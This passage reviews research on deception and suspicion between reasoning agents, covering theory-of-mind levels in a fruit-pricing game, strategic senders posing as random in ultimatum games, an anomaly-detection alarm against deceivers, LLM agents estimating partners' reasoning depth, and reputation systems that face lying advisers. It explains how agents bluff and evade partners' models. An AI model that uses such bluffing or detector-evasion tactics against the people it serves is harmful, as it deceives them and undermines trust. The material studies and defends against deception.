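The results depend mostly on the distance to the apple. When the apple is no more than about 2 steps away, the ToM(1) buyer takes it, whichever fruit it prefers. The orange is then at least 8 steps away, and if the buyer walked that far for it, the seller would conclude that the buyer loved oranges and charge more for them.

The ToM(2) seller ignores the choice at these distances and keeps pricing the two fruits equally, and it loses little by doing so. If naive buyers always took the better fruit, a trusting seller that saw one take an apple 1 step away would learn only that the apple was worth more than 1. That would shift a uniform belief over the apple's possible values by just 0.15 bits.

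As the apple moves further away, bluffing requires a longer walk, and fewer buyers who dislike apples will walk to one. The seller then raises its price for apples with the distance, but by less than the distance, so it discounts the signal without ignoring it. The walk plays roughly the same role as the penalty for lying in Kartik's model, since a signal that is hard to fake keeps some of its value even when the sender wants to mislead.

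When the apple is the more distant fruit, a buyer's choice to take it is stronger evidence to the skeptical seller than to the trusting one that the buyer values apples. A naive buyer that values apples at 7 takes one 7 steps away about half the time. The ToM(1) buyer takes it that often only if it values apples at about 7.5, because it is trying to look less keen on them so that it can get them cheaply later. If buyers followed these cutoffs exactly, a trusting seller would conclude that the apple was worth between 7 and 10 to the buyer, or 8.5 on average, and a skeptical seller would conclude that it was worth between 7.5 and 10, or 8.75 on average. The skeptical seller's belief would shift by 2 bits, compared with 1.74 for the trusting seller.

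Alon and colleagues graph the shift in belief only for the nearer fruit, which the buyer is more likely to take. That graph makes the skeptical seller look uniformly less responsive, but the seller's prices show a stronger reaction to a distant choice. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarizes the study by describing the seller as discounting behavior by ignoring it, which is only part of what the seller does. This suspicion makes the seller less sure of the buyer after an easy choice and more sure after a hard one.

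The ToM(3) buyer mostly behaves as a ToM(1) buyer would, because if it departed much from what the skeptical seller expects, the seller would badly overprice the buyer's preferred fruit. It still manages a few small deceptions when the fruits are almost equally far away. Between 3 and 3.5 steps, for example, the ToM(3) buyer reveals less about its tastes, whereas the ToM(1) buyer starts to reveal more. The ToM(2) seller also models its buyer much more accurately than the ToM(0) seller did.

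Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that each further level of reasoning brings less benefit, at least in games like this one. They link it to the ToM(2) seller's cautious prices, which leave a cleverer buyer little to exploit. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) describes a different outcome in a simulated society, where investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, and this produced a cycle of escalation. The two results are compatible, since the society's mix of strategies changed over time, while the fruit game is a single meeting between two agents at fixed levels.

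### What the designers supplied

Alon and colleagues place their work in a tradition known as "reward is enough", which holds that complex social behavior can emerge from maximizing reward without any special provision for it. They contrast it with *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which puts concealment directly into an agent's training. In that method, an agent called Alice knows the goal of a task and another, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone to maximize:

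expected reward + weight × information that her behavior gives about the goal

Alice learns to make her goal obvious when the weight is positive and to hide it when the weight is negative. In two simple games, Bob earned more after watching an Alice trained to share her goal and less after watching one trained to hide it. Alice has no model of Bob and never meets him in training, so she can't tell which information he could use. But if her behavior carries no information about the goal, no observer could guess the goal better than chance by watching her.

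Models of the receiver differ in a similar way. *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009) adds an explicit trust rating to the interactive POMDP. Each agent has a hidden trustworthiness that can change over time and affects what the agent finds rewarding. Its partners adjust their estimate of this trustworthiness when the agent acts unexpectedly. The rating lets them respond to an agent that cooperates while the stakes are low and betrays them once the stakes rise. In the fruit game, the buyer can become distrustful without a separate rating because its distrust follows from what it stands to gain.

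The fruit game includes no reward for deceiving or distrusting, but it assigns each agent a level and gives it a correct account of the game, including its partner's payoffs. It also gives each agent an accurate model of a partner one level down, and in most of the pairings described, the actual partner is at most one step beyond that model. The abstract says that sellers "learn" to reinterpret or discard signals, but the agents meet only once and no seller changes its method through experience. The simulation therefore shows that a reward-seeking agent becomes skeptical if it already understands how its partner might mislead it, but not how it would come to understand that.

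Alon and colleagues cite work showing that birds of the crow family use ruses to protect their hidden food when another bird is watching, but only if they have stolen food themselves. They also cite an experiment in which children began to deceive after researchers taught them theory-of-mind skills. This limited evidence suggests that experience or teaching can deepen an individual's theory of mind, but neither result involved a receiver's skepticism.

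According to Alon and colleagues, theory of mind leads to deception and skepticism only when the agents' payoffs also conflict. That is plausible, since a buyer who wanted the seller to know its tastes would gain nothing by bluffing. But payoffs always conflict in their game, so they have no cooperative version for comparison. Calvano and colleagues' receiver discounted messages slightly even when its interests matched the sender's.

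Skepticism doesn't seem to require theory of mind either, if it only means discounting signals. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), simulated robots looked for food in an arena that also held poison. They scored a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. They could flash a blue light that other robots could see. Each group had ten robots but only eight could feed at once, so a robot that revealed the food's location risked being pushed off it. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and the highest-scoring robots passed on their networks' settings, with random changes, to the next generation.

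At first the robots flashed at random. Because they gathered around the food, the light was brightest there, and robots evolved to approach it. They then evolved to flash less near food, and the light became much less informative between generations 16 and 46. Their attraction to the light started to fall after generation 36, once there was less to learn from it.

By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food and 32.6% were repelled by the light, though the average robot was still slightly attracted. The repelled robots are weak evidence that robots reinterpreted the signal, because Mitri and colleagues attribute the wide variation to weak selection, which lets chance differences persist when a signal hardly matters.

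The robots took many generations to develop their discounting, which was a general change in how they responded to light. The ToM(2) seller discounts even the first choice it sees, by an amount that varies with distance. This flexibility is the main advantage of reasoning about the sender, but it depends on having the right model of the sender. If the buyer is naive, the ToM(2) seller's suspicion is misplaced.

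### The cost of deeper reasoning

Each additional level of reasoning about a partner requires much more computation. To predict a partner, an agent has to solve the partner's planning problem, which contains the planning problem of the agent one level below. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that if an agent considers M possible models at each level, reasoning l levels deep requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each level, reasoning three levels deep would require solving about a thousand POMDPs.

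Each of those problems can be hard on its own. They are PSPACE-hard when the number of steps to plan for is fixed, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. If there is no limit on the number of steps, no program can solve them all. Programs can still find approximate solutions.

In Seymour and Peterson's model, adding trust multiplies the number of states by 27 for two agents with three possible trust levels, because each state has to include both agents' trustworthiness and an estimate of what one believes about the other.

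The fruit game avoids most of this because it has two fruits, one strategic decision by the buyer, and only one model of the partner at each level. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that computing the best policy at the higher levels accurately and in time is practically infeasible, and note that earlier theoretical work went no higher than ToM(2). They cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average. In his later summary, Alon doubts that people build a computational model of everyone they meet or reason recursively without good cause, and he is now studying how agents could choose how deeply to reason about each partner.

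### Spoken messages

Most signals an agent receives from other agents are messages. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) extends the interactive POMDP to a communicative IPOMDP, in which sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. Each message states a probability for something, such as a tiger being on the left, and the speaker can state a probability it doesn't believe.

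Suppose a hotel guest in Palo Alto expects it to be about 60°F outside, but a friend, Joe, says it is 45°F. The guest should consider how likely Joe would be to believe this if it were true, and how likely he would be to say it given what he believes. Joe's weather app might be set to Chicago, in which case he is sincere but wrong. He might also be a prankster. If he is putting on shorts as he says it, that is evidence that he doesn't believe it himself.

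Gmytrasiewicz calculates sincerity from the speaker's interests. The listener estimates how much the speaker expects to gain from each possible message and assumes that messages with higher expected gains are more likely, using the same softmax rule as the buyers in the fruit game. The listener is therefore predicting honesty for a particular speaker in a particular situation. A listener who could retaliate against Joe later might reasonably trust him more, because a prank would make him less credible in the future.

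At the lowest level, messages have only their literal meaning. A listener there has no model of the speaker, so it can't use Bayes' rule to interpret messages. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that it could take a weighted average of its own belief and the message, and give messages more weight if doing so had led to higher reward before. He leaves the details of that learning for later work.

His worked example is a cooperative tiger game with two agents, in which each growl indicates the tiger's correct location only 60% of the time. An agent that hears only growls from the left needs seven of them to become 94% sure that the tiger is there, which takes until the eighth step. If the agents also exchange honest messages, it reaches that confidence at the fifth step.

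When its partner reports a probability of 0.6, the agent infers that the partner heard a growl from the left, counts this as one more growl, and arrives at 0.77. The partner's later messages partly repeat what the agent told it earlier, but the agent keeps track of how the partner reached its belief, so it doesn't count the same growl twice.

The agents in this example have the same payoffs and know it, so neither has a reason to lie. If the listener suspected otherwise, Gmytrasiewicz writes, it would have to consider that a partner who heard a growl from the right might report the left to get a gullible listener to open the wrong door. It would also grow more suspicious as the partner's messages diverged from the growls it heard itself. He doesn't calculate this case. It could turn out differently from the fruit game, where a buyer had to walk to the wrong fruit to mislead the seller, because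 an agent in this framework can send a false message without giving up any reward.

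## What goes wrong when an agent misjudges how strategic its partner is?

The skeptical seller in the fruit game is right to be suspicious because it meets the kind of buyer it expects. But an agent that reasons to a fixed depth will sometimes meet a partner that plans less than it assumes, and will mistake simple behavior for scheming. It may also miss real schemes when a partner plans more than it assumes.

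Psychologists call the first error overmentalizing. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, illustrate it with a person whose friend doesn't wave back in the street. The friend may simply not have looked. A more elaborate explanation is that the friend looked and chose not to wave, and a still more elaborate one is that the friend came to that street to upset the person by pretending not to see them. They call an agent's level its depth of mentalizing, or DoM(k). These levels work like the ToM levels in the fruit game, so an agent overmentalizes whenever its partner is more than one level below it.

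### An ultimatum game with three kinds of sender

To see what this error costs, Alon and colleagues simulated a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it rejects, neither gets anything. Each player also has a minimum, below which a deal isn't worth having:

sender's payoff from a deal = 1 − offer − sender's minimum

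receiver's payoff from a deal = offer − receiver's minimum

The sender's minimum is 0.1 or 0.5 and the receiver's is 0 or 0.35, and neither player knows the other's. The offers are money but also signals that help the receiver work out what kind of sender it has and whether rejecting an offer would do any good.

A random sender offers any amount with equal probability and ignores the receiver's responses. A threshold sender, at DoM(−1), reacts to responses but has no model of the receiver. It opens with 0, raises its offer after a rejection, never raises it after an acceptance, and stops when a better offer would leave it with less than its minimum.

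The DoM(0) receiver knows about these two kinds of sender and can usually tell them apart from the first offer. If offers come in steps of 0.1, a threshold sender almost always opens with 0, while a random sender does so one time in eleven. Against a threshold sender, the receiver rejects low offers to get higher ones. If it turns down five offers and accepts 0.5 from the sixth round on, it collects 3.5 by the end (ignoring a slight discount on later rewards). If it accepted 0.1 in the second round, the offers would stay there and it would collect 1.1. Rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't raise them, so the receiver accepts anything above its minimum from that sender.

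A strategic DoM(1) sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would almost never do. Once the receiver has classed it as random, it drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept and stays there. Even after a long run of identical low offers, the DoM(0) receiver can't tell it from a random sender, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that run as any other particular run.

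The DoM(2) receiver expects the sender's pose and bluffs in return. If its minimum is 0, it rejects low offers to pass for a receiver whose minimum is 0.35. This gets better offers from a strategic sender with a minimum of 0.5. It makes little difference with a sender whose minimum is 0.1, which was already fairly generous. Because the sender never has to offer more than 0.4, it still earns more than the receiver, but by a smaller margin.

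Alon and colleagues ran each pairing with 20 random seeds. Each receiver was wrong about one kind of sender.

| Sender | Opening offer | Conclusion of the DoM(0) receiver | Conclusion of the DoM(2) receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | anything from 0 to 1 | random, after about 2 rounds | random, after about 5 rounds |
| Threshold | 0 | threshold | random (wrong) |
| Strategic | 0.1 to 0.4 | random (wrong) | strategic |

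### How the suspicious receiver traps itself

The DoM(2) receiver's slowness with a random sender isn't really a mistake. If a strategic sender might be imitating a random one, random-looking offers have a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so any careful receiver would need to see more of them. The extra three rounds guard against this imitation, which some senders do use.

Its error about threshold senders is more expensive, and it sustains itself:

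1. The threshold sender opens with 0.
2. The receiver can imagine only strategic and random senders. A strategic sender would have opened higher, so it concludes that this one is random.
3. Bargaining with a random sender is pointless, so the receiver accepts whatever meets its minimum.
4. The threshold sender takes the acceptance as a sign that it has offered enough, and doesn't raise its offer.
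5. The receiver sees another low offer. A random sender could have made that one too, so it keeps its belief and accepts again.

A few rejections would break the loop, because the sender would raise its offer after each one, and a random sender would be unlikely to keep doing that. But the receiver has no reason to reject anything as long as it believes the sender is random. The problem should be worst for a receiver with a minimum of 0. A receiver with a minimum of 0.35 would reject the opening offers whoever made them, and the sender would raise them to 0.4.

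Alon and colleagues conclude that overly cautious agents come to believe that an innocent partner is trying to trick them, and do worse as a result. In the simulations, though, the receiver suspects a trick when the sender is random, and it drops that belief after about five rounds. It loses more when it believes that the sender has no plan and responds by giving up instead of fighting back. The receiver's sophistication is still to blame, since its model accounts for strategic senders but not simple ones.

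In all these runs, the players nearly always chose their best option, because the temperature, which sets how random their choices are, was only 0.01. At that temperature, a threshold sender is about 22,000 times as likely to make one offer as another that pays it 0.1 less. Alon and colleagues also tried a temperature of 1, which makes the better offer only about 1.1 times as likely. The DoM(0) receiver could then barely identify any sender, and the strategic sender still fooled it, though the receiver was less sure of its conclusion.

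The DoM(2) receiver made a different mistake in the noisy game. It mistook a random sender for a strategic one with a minimum of 0.1 that was carrying out its plan erratically. It ruled out a minimum of 0.5 because the offers were too high. It no longer took the random offers for a trick, though. Alon and colleagues conclude that ambiguous behavior leads to undue suspicion only if the receiver also thinks the behavior is deliberate. They call ambiguity and perceived intent together necessary and sufficient for undue suspicion, which is a strong claim to base on two temperatures in one game.

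### A hypothesis about paranoia

Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to innocent behavior, whereas researchers have often treated psychiatric conditions as failures of theory of mind. If people with paranoid beliefs avoid the actions that would disprove them, this could also help explain why the beliefs last so long.

This is only a hypothesis, since the study had no human participants. Alon and colleagues propose to test it by having volunteers play the same game, for at least 12 rounds at a time, against computer senders at different levels. They predict that people who are prone to paranoia will reason too deeply about simple senders, and that patients with persecutory delusions will do so more often and take longer to adjust. They expect both groups to do as well as anyone else against strategic senders. This last prediction is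 the most useful because people with a general deficit in theory of mind should do worse against strategic senders.

### An alarm for partners beyond the agent's understanding

A receiver that reasons too shallowly can't correct the problem just by considering that the sender might be cleverer. To model a DoM(1) sender, a DoM(0) receiver would need to model someone who is modeling it, and it would then no longer be DoM(0). A receiver with more levels has the same problem, because there can always be a sender one level higher.

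*ℵ-IPOMDP* ("aleph-IPOMDP"; Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent a way to notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. The paper compares the agent to ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. Even without understanding the disguise, the guards can notice that the newcomer feasts and does no work.

They tested the idea in the same ultimatum game, where a strategic sender keeps 40% to 70% more than an unprotected DoM(0) receiver expects it to. The protected receiver looks for discrepancies of this kind. In every round, it runs two checks on each type of sender that it can imagine:

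- **Offers.** It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. The real sequence passes if the amount it shrinks falls between the δ and 1 − δ quantiles of the simulated ones. A sender that poses as random but offers 0.1 every time produces a sequence that shrinks too much.
- **Rewards.** It simulates how much it would have earned from that type by now. Its real total passes if it falls between the ω and 1 − ω quantiles of the simulated totals.

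A type remains possible only under this rule:

possible now = possible last round AND offers pass AND rewards pass

A type that fails once is ruled out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver concludes that its partner is outside its model and switches to a policy that doesn't depend on beliefs about the partner. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every remaining offer, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

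Carrying out the threat costs the receiver money too, but the receiver hopes not to have to. A strategic sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows in advance what will set off the alarm and has a reason to behave better. A sender that couldn't foresee the threat wouldn't be deterred by it. The threat is similar to the penalty for lying in Kartik's model, except that the receiver imposes it.

### What the alarm gains and what it costs

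With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Strategic senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total believable. Eventually they could no longer gain by doing this, and the receiver's low total set off the alarm. With δ and ω both at 0.3, the sender with a minimum of 0.1 set it off after only six rounds.

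A smaller ratio doesn't mean the receiver is better off. An unprotected receiver earns about 0.1 per round from a strategic sender, which Alon and colleagues call the sucker payoff. They tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. When the sender's minimum was 0.1, most combinations beat the sucker payoff and the best doubled it, though some cut the receiver's reward by more than half. When the sender's minimum was 0.5, the receiver beat the sucker payoff only if δ and ω were both 0.1. With the other combinations, the alarm sounded early and both players did badly. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, described the outcome as more equitable "if potentially less lucrative".

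False alarms are a serious problem. A receiver that accepts everything from a truly random sender earns 0.5 per round on average. Even lenient settings lowered this to about 0.4, and strict ones left the receiver with almost nothing. The chance of a false alarm was below one half when both settings were 0.1 and rose to almost 1 when they were high.

The detection rule itself explains much of this. When ω is 0.3, a total passes only if it lands in the middle 40% of the simulated totals, so a truly random sender fails about 60% of the time on a single check. When ω is 0.1, it still fails about 20% of the time, and the receiver repeats the check every round and never forgives a failure. (Alon and colleagues sometimes describe a small ω as a tight limit, but their algorithm makes it a loose one.)

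The alarm also goes off when a partner is unexpectedly generous, or simpler than the agent assumes, so it would be a poor remedy for the DoM(2) receiver's trap. That receiver might notice that a threshold sender doesn't behave like a random one, but it would then reject every offer for the rest of the game, including the better offers its earlier rejections had produced.

A second game shows that the harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. Each entry is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses, and both learn their winnings only at the end.

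| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies and the row player knows it. A naive row player picks the top row, which has the higher average. A DoM(0) column player infers the table from this and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing. A DoM(1) row player opens with the bottom row instead, so the column player thinks the second table applies and picks the left column, where it loses 4 points. This bluff puts the row player 7 points ahead on average.

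A DoM(2) column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, winning 2 from the row player each round. The row player can't model such an opponent, so it attributes the losses to chance and keeps bluffing.

Alon and colleagues then gave the alarm to this row player. It can't check its rewards because they are hidden, so it checks how often the column player picks each column. A type of opponent passes if each of these frequencies differs from the expected frequency by no more than a fraction δ of the expected value. When the alarm sounds, the row player switches to minimax, choosing the row with the best worst case. This is the top row, where it never loses, while in the bottom row it can lose 2. The column player responds by moving to the middle column, and both players get 0 per round.

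The alarm made a bluffer act honestly, and a false alarm would have done the agent little harm because the top row is safe against any partner. An agent with a fallback this safe can use a sensitive alarm. The receiver in the ultimatum game can't, because its fallback destroys all the value of the deal. Alon and colleagues suggest gentler designs, such as a warning before any retaliation if the players can communicate, and an alarm that reports how well the partner fits each type instead of just yes or no.

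They also suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce something like paranoia without overmentalizing. This competes with their earlier explanation, since even an agent that reasons shallowly can have a sensitive alarm. They haven't tested this idea on people either.

### Would uncertainty about the partner's level help?

Both the trapped receiver and the deceived one are certain of their partner's level. In the paranoia paper, Alon and colleagues suggest letting a DoM(k) agent spread its belief over every level from −1 to k − 1, as in the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues' model of how people play games. This would take more computation.

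A small calculation suggests that the DoM(2) receiver would stop mistaking a threshold sender for a random one if it gave threshold senders some probability from the start. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.45 to a random sender, 0.45 to a strategic sender and 0.10 to a threshold sender. An opening offer of 0 almost rules out a strategic sender and is 11 times as likely from a threshold sender as from a random one, so the probability of a threshold sender rises from 0.10 to 0.71. The receiver loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 0, and if the next offer is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.96. The original receiver starts with a probability of 0 for threshold senders, so Bayes' rule can never raise it.

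The receiver would still be slow to recognize a random sender, because strategic senders would still imitate random ones. Spreading its belief across levels also wouldn't help a DoM(0) receiver against a strategic sender. The only level below its own is −1, so it has no other levels to be uncertain about. Uncertainty therefore helps with partners below an agent's own level, and an alarm helps with partners above it. Alon and colleagues propose combining the two in *ℵ-IPOMDP* by adding all the lower levels to the types that the agent checks. The alarm would then no longer go off just because a partner was simple.

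People seem to have this kind of uncertainty already. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had 553 participants play variations of rock-paper-scissors. A level-0 player tends to repeat recent moves, a level-1 player tries to beat those moves, and a level-2 player tries to beat the level-1 player. A model in which players constantly revise their beliefs about the opponent's level explained the participants' choices better than several standard models of learning.

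In two parts of the study, 86 of the participants faced programmed opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. Over 95% of them adapted to their opponents, and about 80% adapted to all three levels, but their speed varied widely. The model estimates this speed for each person, so it could help test the paranoia hypothesis. It also assumes that people can recognize only levels below their own maximum, which was estimated at 3 for 79% of participants. None of the programmed opponents was above level 2, so these games provide little evidence of how most people cope with an opponent whose level they can't recognize.

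Misjudging a partner's level can also hurt agents that have no reason to deceive each other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents chose between two options for 15 rounds. Both agents scored 5 points whenever their choices differed, and they started from a round in which they had chosen the same thing. A level-0 agent switches after such a failure, while a level-1 agent expects its partner to switch and so stays. Together they scored the maximum of 75 points, but two level-1 agents scored 0 because each kept waiting for the other to switch. With a third option and more random choices, pairs that misjudged each other did much better because there were more ways to succeed by accident.

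Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts what partners at levels 0, 1 and 2 would do, tracks which predictions come true, and responds to the level it settles on. With partners at a fixed level, it scored at least 70 points. It can't always tell level 0 from level 2, because a level-0 agent switches and so does a level-2 agent, which expects a level-1 partner to stay. The confusion is harmless in this game because the right response to both is the same.

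The result was very different when two of these adaptive agents played each other. In one version, each agent always trusted the level with the fewest wrong predictions so far, and the pair scored 0. They began with identical records and saw identical failures, so they probably kept switching levels at the same time. In the other version, each wrong prediction cut a level's weight by about 63%, and the agent picked a level with probability proportional to its weight. Pairs of these agents averaged 68 points when they could see only the partner's last move, and 64 when they could see how often the partner had chosen each option. The randomness lowered each agent's score by a point or two against most fixed partners, but it let one agent move while the other stayed.

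## How can an agent learn from a sender's track record?

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents estimated a partner's level by counting how often their predictions about the partner came true. A receiver can estimate a sender's accuracy in much the same way. It must find out the truth at least some of the time, but it doesn't need to know why the sender makes mistakes.

### Counting right and wrong reports

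The simplest method comes from research on online marketplaces, where strangers have to decide whether to deal with each other. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) keep two counts for each participant, r for good results and s for bad ones:

expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A sender with 8 correct reports and 2 wrong ones has an expected reliability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 come from a flat prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An unknown sender's expected reliability therefore begins at 0.5, and one correct report raises it to 0.67 instead of 1.

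This average is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve showing how probable each possible reliability is. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates. Its standard deviation is 0.12 after 8 correct reports out of 10 and 0.04 after 80 out of 100. A cautious receiver can act on the low end of the plausible range. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the bottom of a 95% confidence interval, which is 0.49 for 8 out of 10 and 0.71 for 80 out of 100. It also keeps a separate record for each subject, so an agent that has earned trust in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine.

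A receiver can't judge how informative a message is from the sender's accuracy alone. If 8 of the last 10 claims were true, a sender that always says "yes" was right 8 times, although its answers carry no information.

The basic method also assumes that a sender's reliability never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Jøsang and Ismail relax this by multiplying both old counts by a forgetting factor, λ, before adding each new result:

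new r = λ × old r + 1 if the result was good

new s = λ × old s + 1 if the result was bad

One of their examples is a sender with 25 good results followed by 25 bad ones. If the receiver forgets nothing, its estimate falls back to 0.5 only after all 25 bad results. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate drops below 0.5 after seven bad results and ends at 0.14. But r, the discounted count of good results, can then never exceed 10, so even a sender that has always been right can't get above 0.92. The best factor depends on how often senders change, which a receiver usually has to guess.

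### Discounting an adviser or decoding it

A buyer that has never dealt with a seller can ask other buyers about that seller, but these advisers may be mistaken or lying. Two systems from 2006 use an adviser's track record in different ways to deal with this problem.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) discounts inaccurate advisers. Each adviser reports how many good and bad deals it has had with a seller. If the buyer simply added these numbers to its own counts, an adviser could gain influence by claiming a lot of experience. In one example, an estimate of 0.66 based on about 800 deals falls to 0.61 when the buyer adds a report of 0.5 based on 400 deals, and to 0.51 if the report claims 10,000.

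TRAVOS therefore calculates a weight for each report, ρ. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges and finds the one that contains the adviser's estimate. It then looks up the adviser's earlier reports in that range and counts how the buyer's own deals with those sellers turned out. From these counts it works out ρ, the probability that the true success rate was in the range the adviser gave. The report then shrinks toward a neutral value:

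adjusted estimate = 0.5 + ρ × (adviser's estimate − 0.5)

TRAVOS moves the spread of the estimate toward that of a flat prior by the same proportion, which sharply reduces any exaggerated experience.

Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, object that discounting throws information away. Their system, BLADE, learns what each adviser tends to say after each kind of outcome. With a flat prior, its estimate is:

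chance of a report after an outcome = (times the adviser gave that report after that outcome + 1) / (times that outcome occurred + number of possible reports)

When a new report arrives, BLADE uses Bayes' rule to work backward:

chance of an outcome given the report ∝ chance of the report after that outcome × chance of the outcome

BLADE adds the estimated probability of a good outcome to the seller's good count, and the rest to its bad count. An adviser may be lying or may just have different tastes, such as caring more about packaging than speed. BLADE doesn't have to distinguish these cases, as long as the adviser is consistent.

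Suppose an adviser has reported on 20 deliveries, and the buyer has since learned that 10 were punctual and 10 were late. The adviser praised only 1 of the punctual deliveries but 9 of the late ones. It now praises a seller the buyer has never used.

| Method | Estimated chance that the seller is punctual, after one favorable report | After ten favorable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the adviser at its word | 0.67 | 0.92 |
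| TRAVOS | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BLADE | 0.39 | 0.14 |

TRAVOS gives the adviser a weight of almost zero, assuming its earlier praise was in the same range as the new report. BLADE estimates that praise has a probability of 2/12 after a punctual delivery and 10/12 after a late one. The first favorable report therefore means that there is only a 1/6 chance that the delivery was on time. (The last column keeps the adviser's estimated habits fixed while the ten reports come in.)

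Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and a version of the beta system that drops reports far from the majority. Their simulated market had 20 advisers, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 it didn't. As the proportion of deceptive advisers rose, TRAVOS and the beta system became less accurate, but BLADE did not. But the deceptive advisers always reported the opposite of what they had seen, which is the easiest kind of lie to decode. When the advisers were erratic instead, BLADE did about as well as the other two, because random reports contain no information to recover.

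In Teacy and colleagues' own tests, advice still helped TRAVOS when half of the 20 advisers were lying, but when all 20 were lying, buyers with no experience of their own did worse than if they had guessed 0.5 for every seller.

Both systems need reports that the buyer can compare with what it knows, but of different kinds. TRAVOS needs earlier reports in the same range as the new one. Without any, ρ is 0.2, so an unknown adviser's estimate of 0.9 counts as 0.58. If the buyer's next ten deals with sellers that the adviser rated in the top range all go well, ρ rises to 0.91.

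BLADE needs reports on every kind of outcome. A buyer that has only used punctual sellers has no evidence of how an adviser rates late ones. BLADE also needs more data when ratings are more detailed. If deliveries fall into five classes and advisers score them from 1 to 10, BLADE must learn 50 probabilities for each adviser.

BLADE's mistakes can also be more harmful. If a dishonest adviser becomes honest, a buyer using TRAVOS will ignore good advice for a while, but a buyer using BLADE will believe the opposite of the truth. An adviser that knows the buyer is reversing its reports could deliberately mislead the buyer by telling the truth. BLADE includes a forgetting factor to help it adapt, but the buyer will be wrong until enough new evidence arrives.

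### New names and betrayals

A sender with 2 correct reports and 8 wrong ones has an expected reliability of 0.25, but it can reset this to 0.5 by returning under a new name. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this a whitewashing attack. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to get sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out, she moved to others with new stories, the last known being that she was dying of AIDS.

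Friedman and Resnick study a game in which strangers meet in random pairs. Both get 1 if they cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. When names are permanent, players can keep everyone cooperating by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But when new names are free, a player can defect, change names and collect 2 again from the next trusting partner.

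"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies players who can easily change their names. It proves that if players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no equilibrium in a large population has much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment from established players until they have a good record of their own. Suspicion of newcomers is therefore reasonable when names are easy to change, even though most newcomers may be honest.

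An entry fee would make new names expensive, but it would also keep out people who expect to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer certificates that give each person a single permanent name in each community without revealing their identity. The harm done by distrusting newcomers also depends on how many there are. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, found that penalizing all newcomers significantly hurt a system's performance only when turnover was high.

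Forgetting can have an effect similar to whitewashing. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* moves an inactive agent's score halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.7 this way is sensible, since the agent may have changed. But an agent with a score of 0.2 can raise it to 0.35 just by staying inactive for 30 days.

A sender can also build a good record in order to exploit it later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

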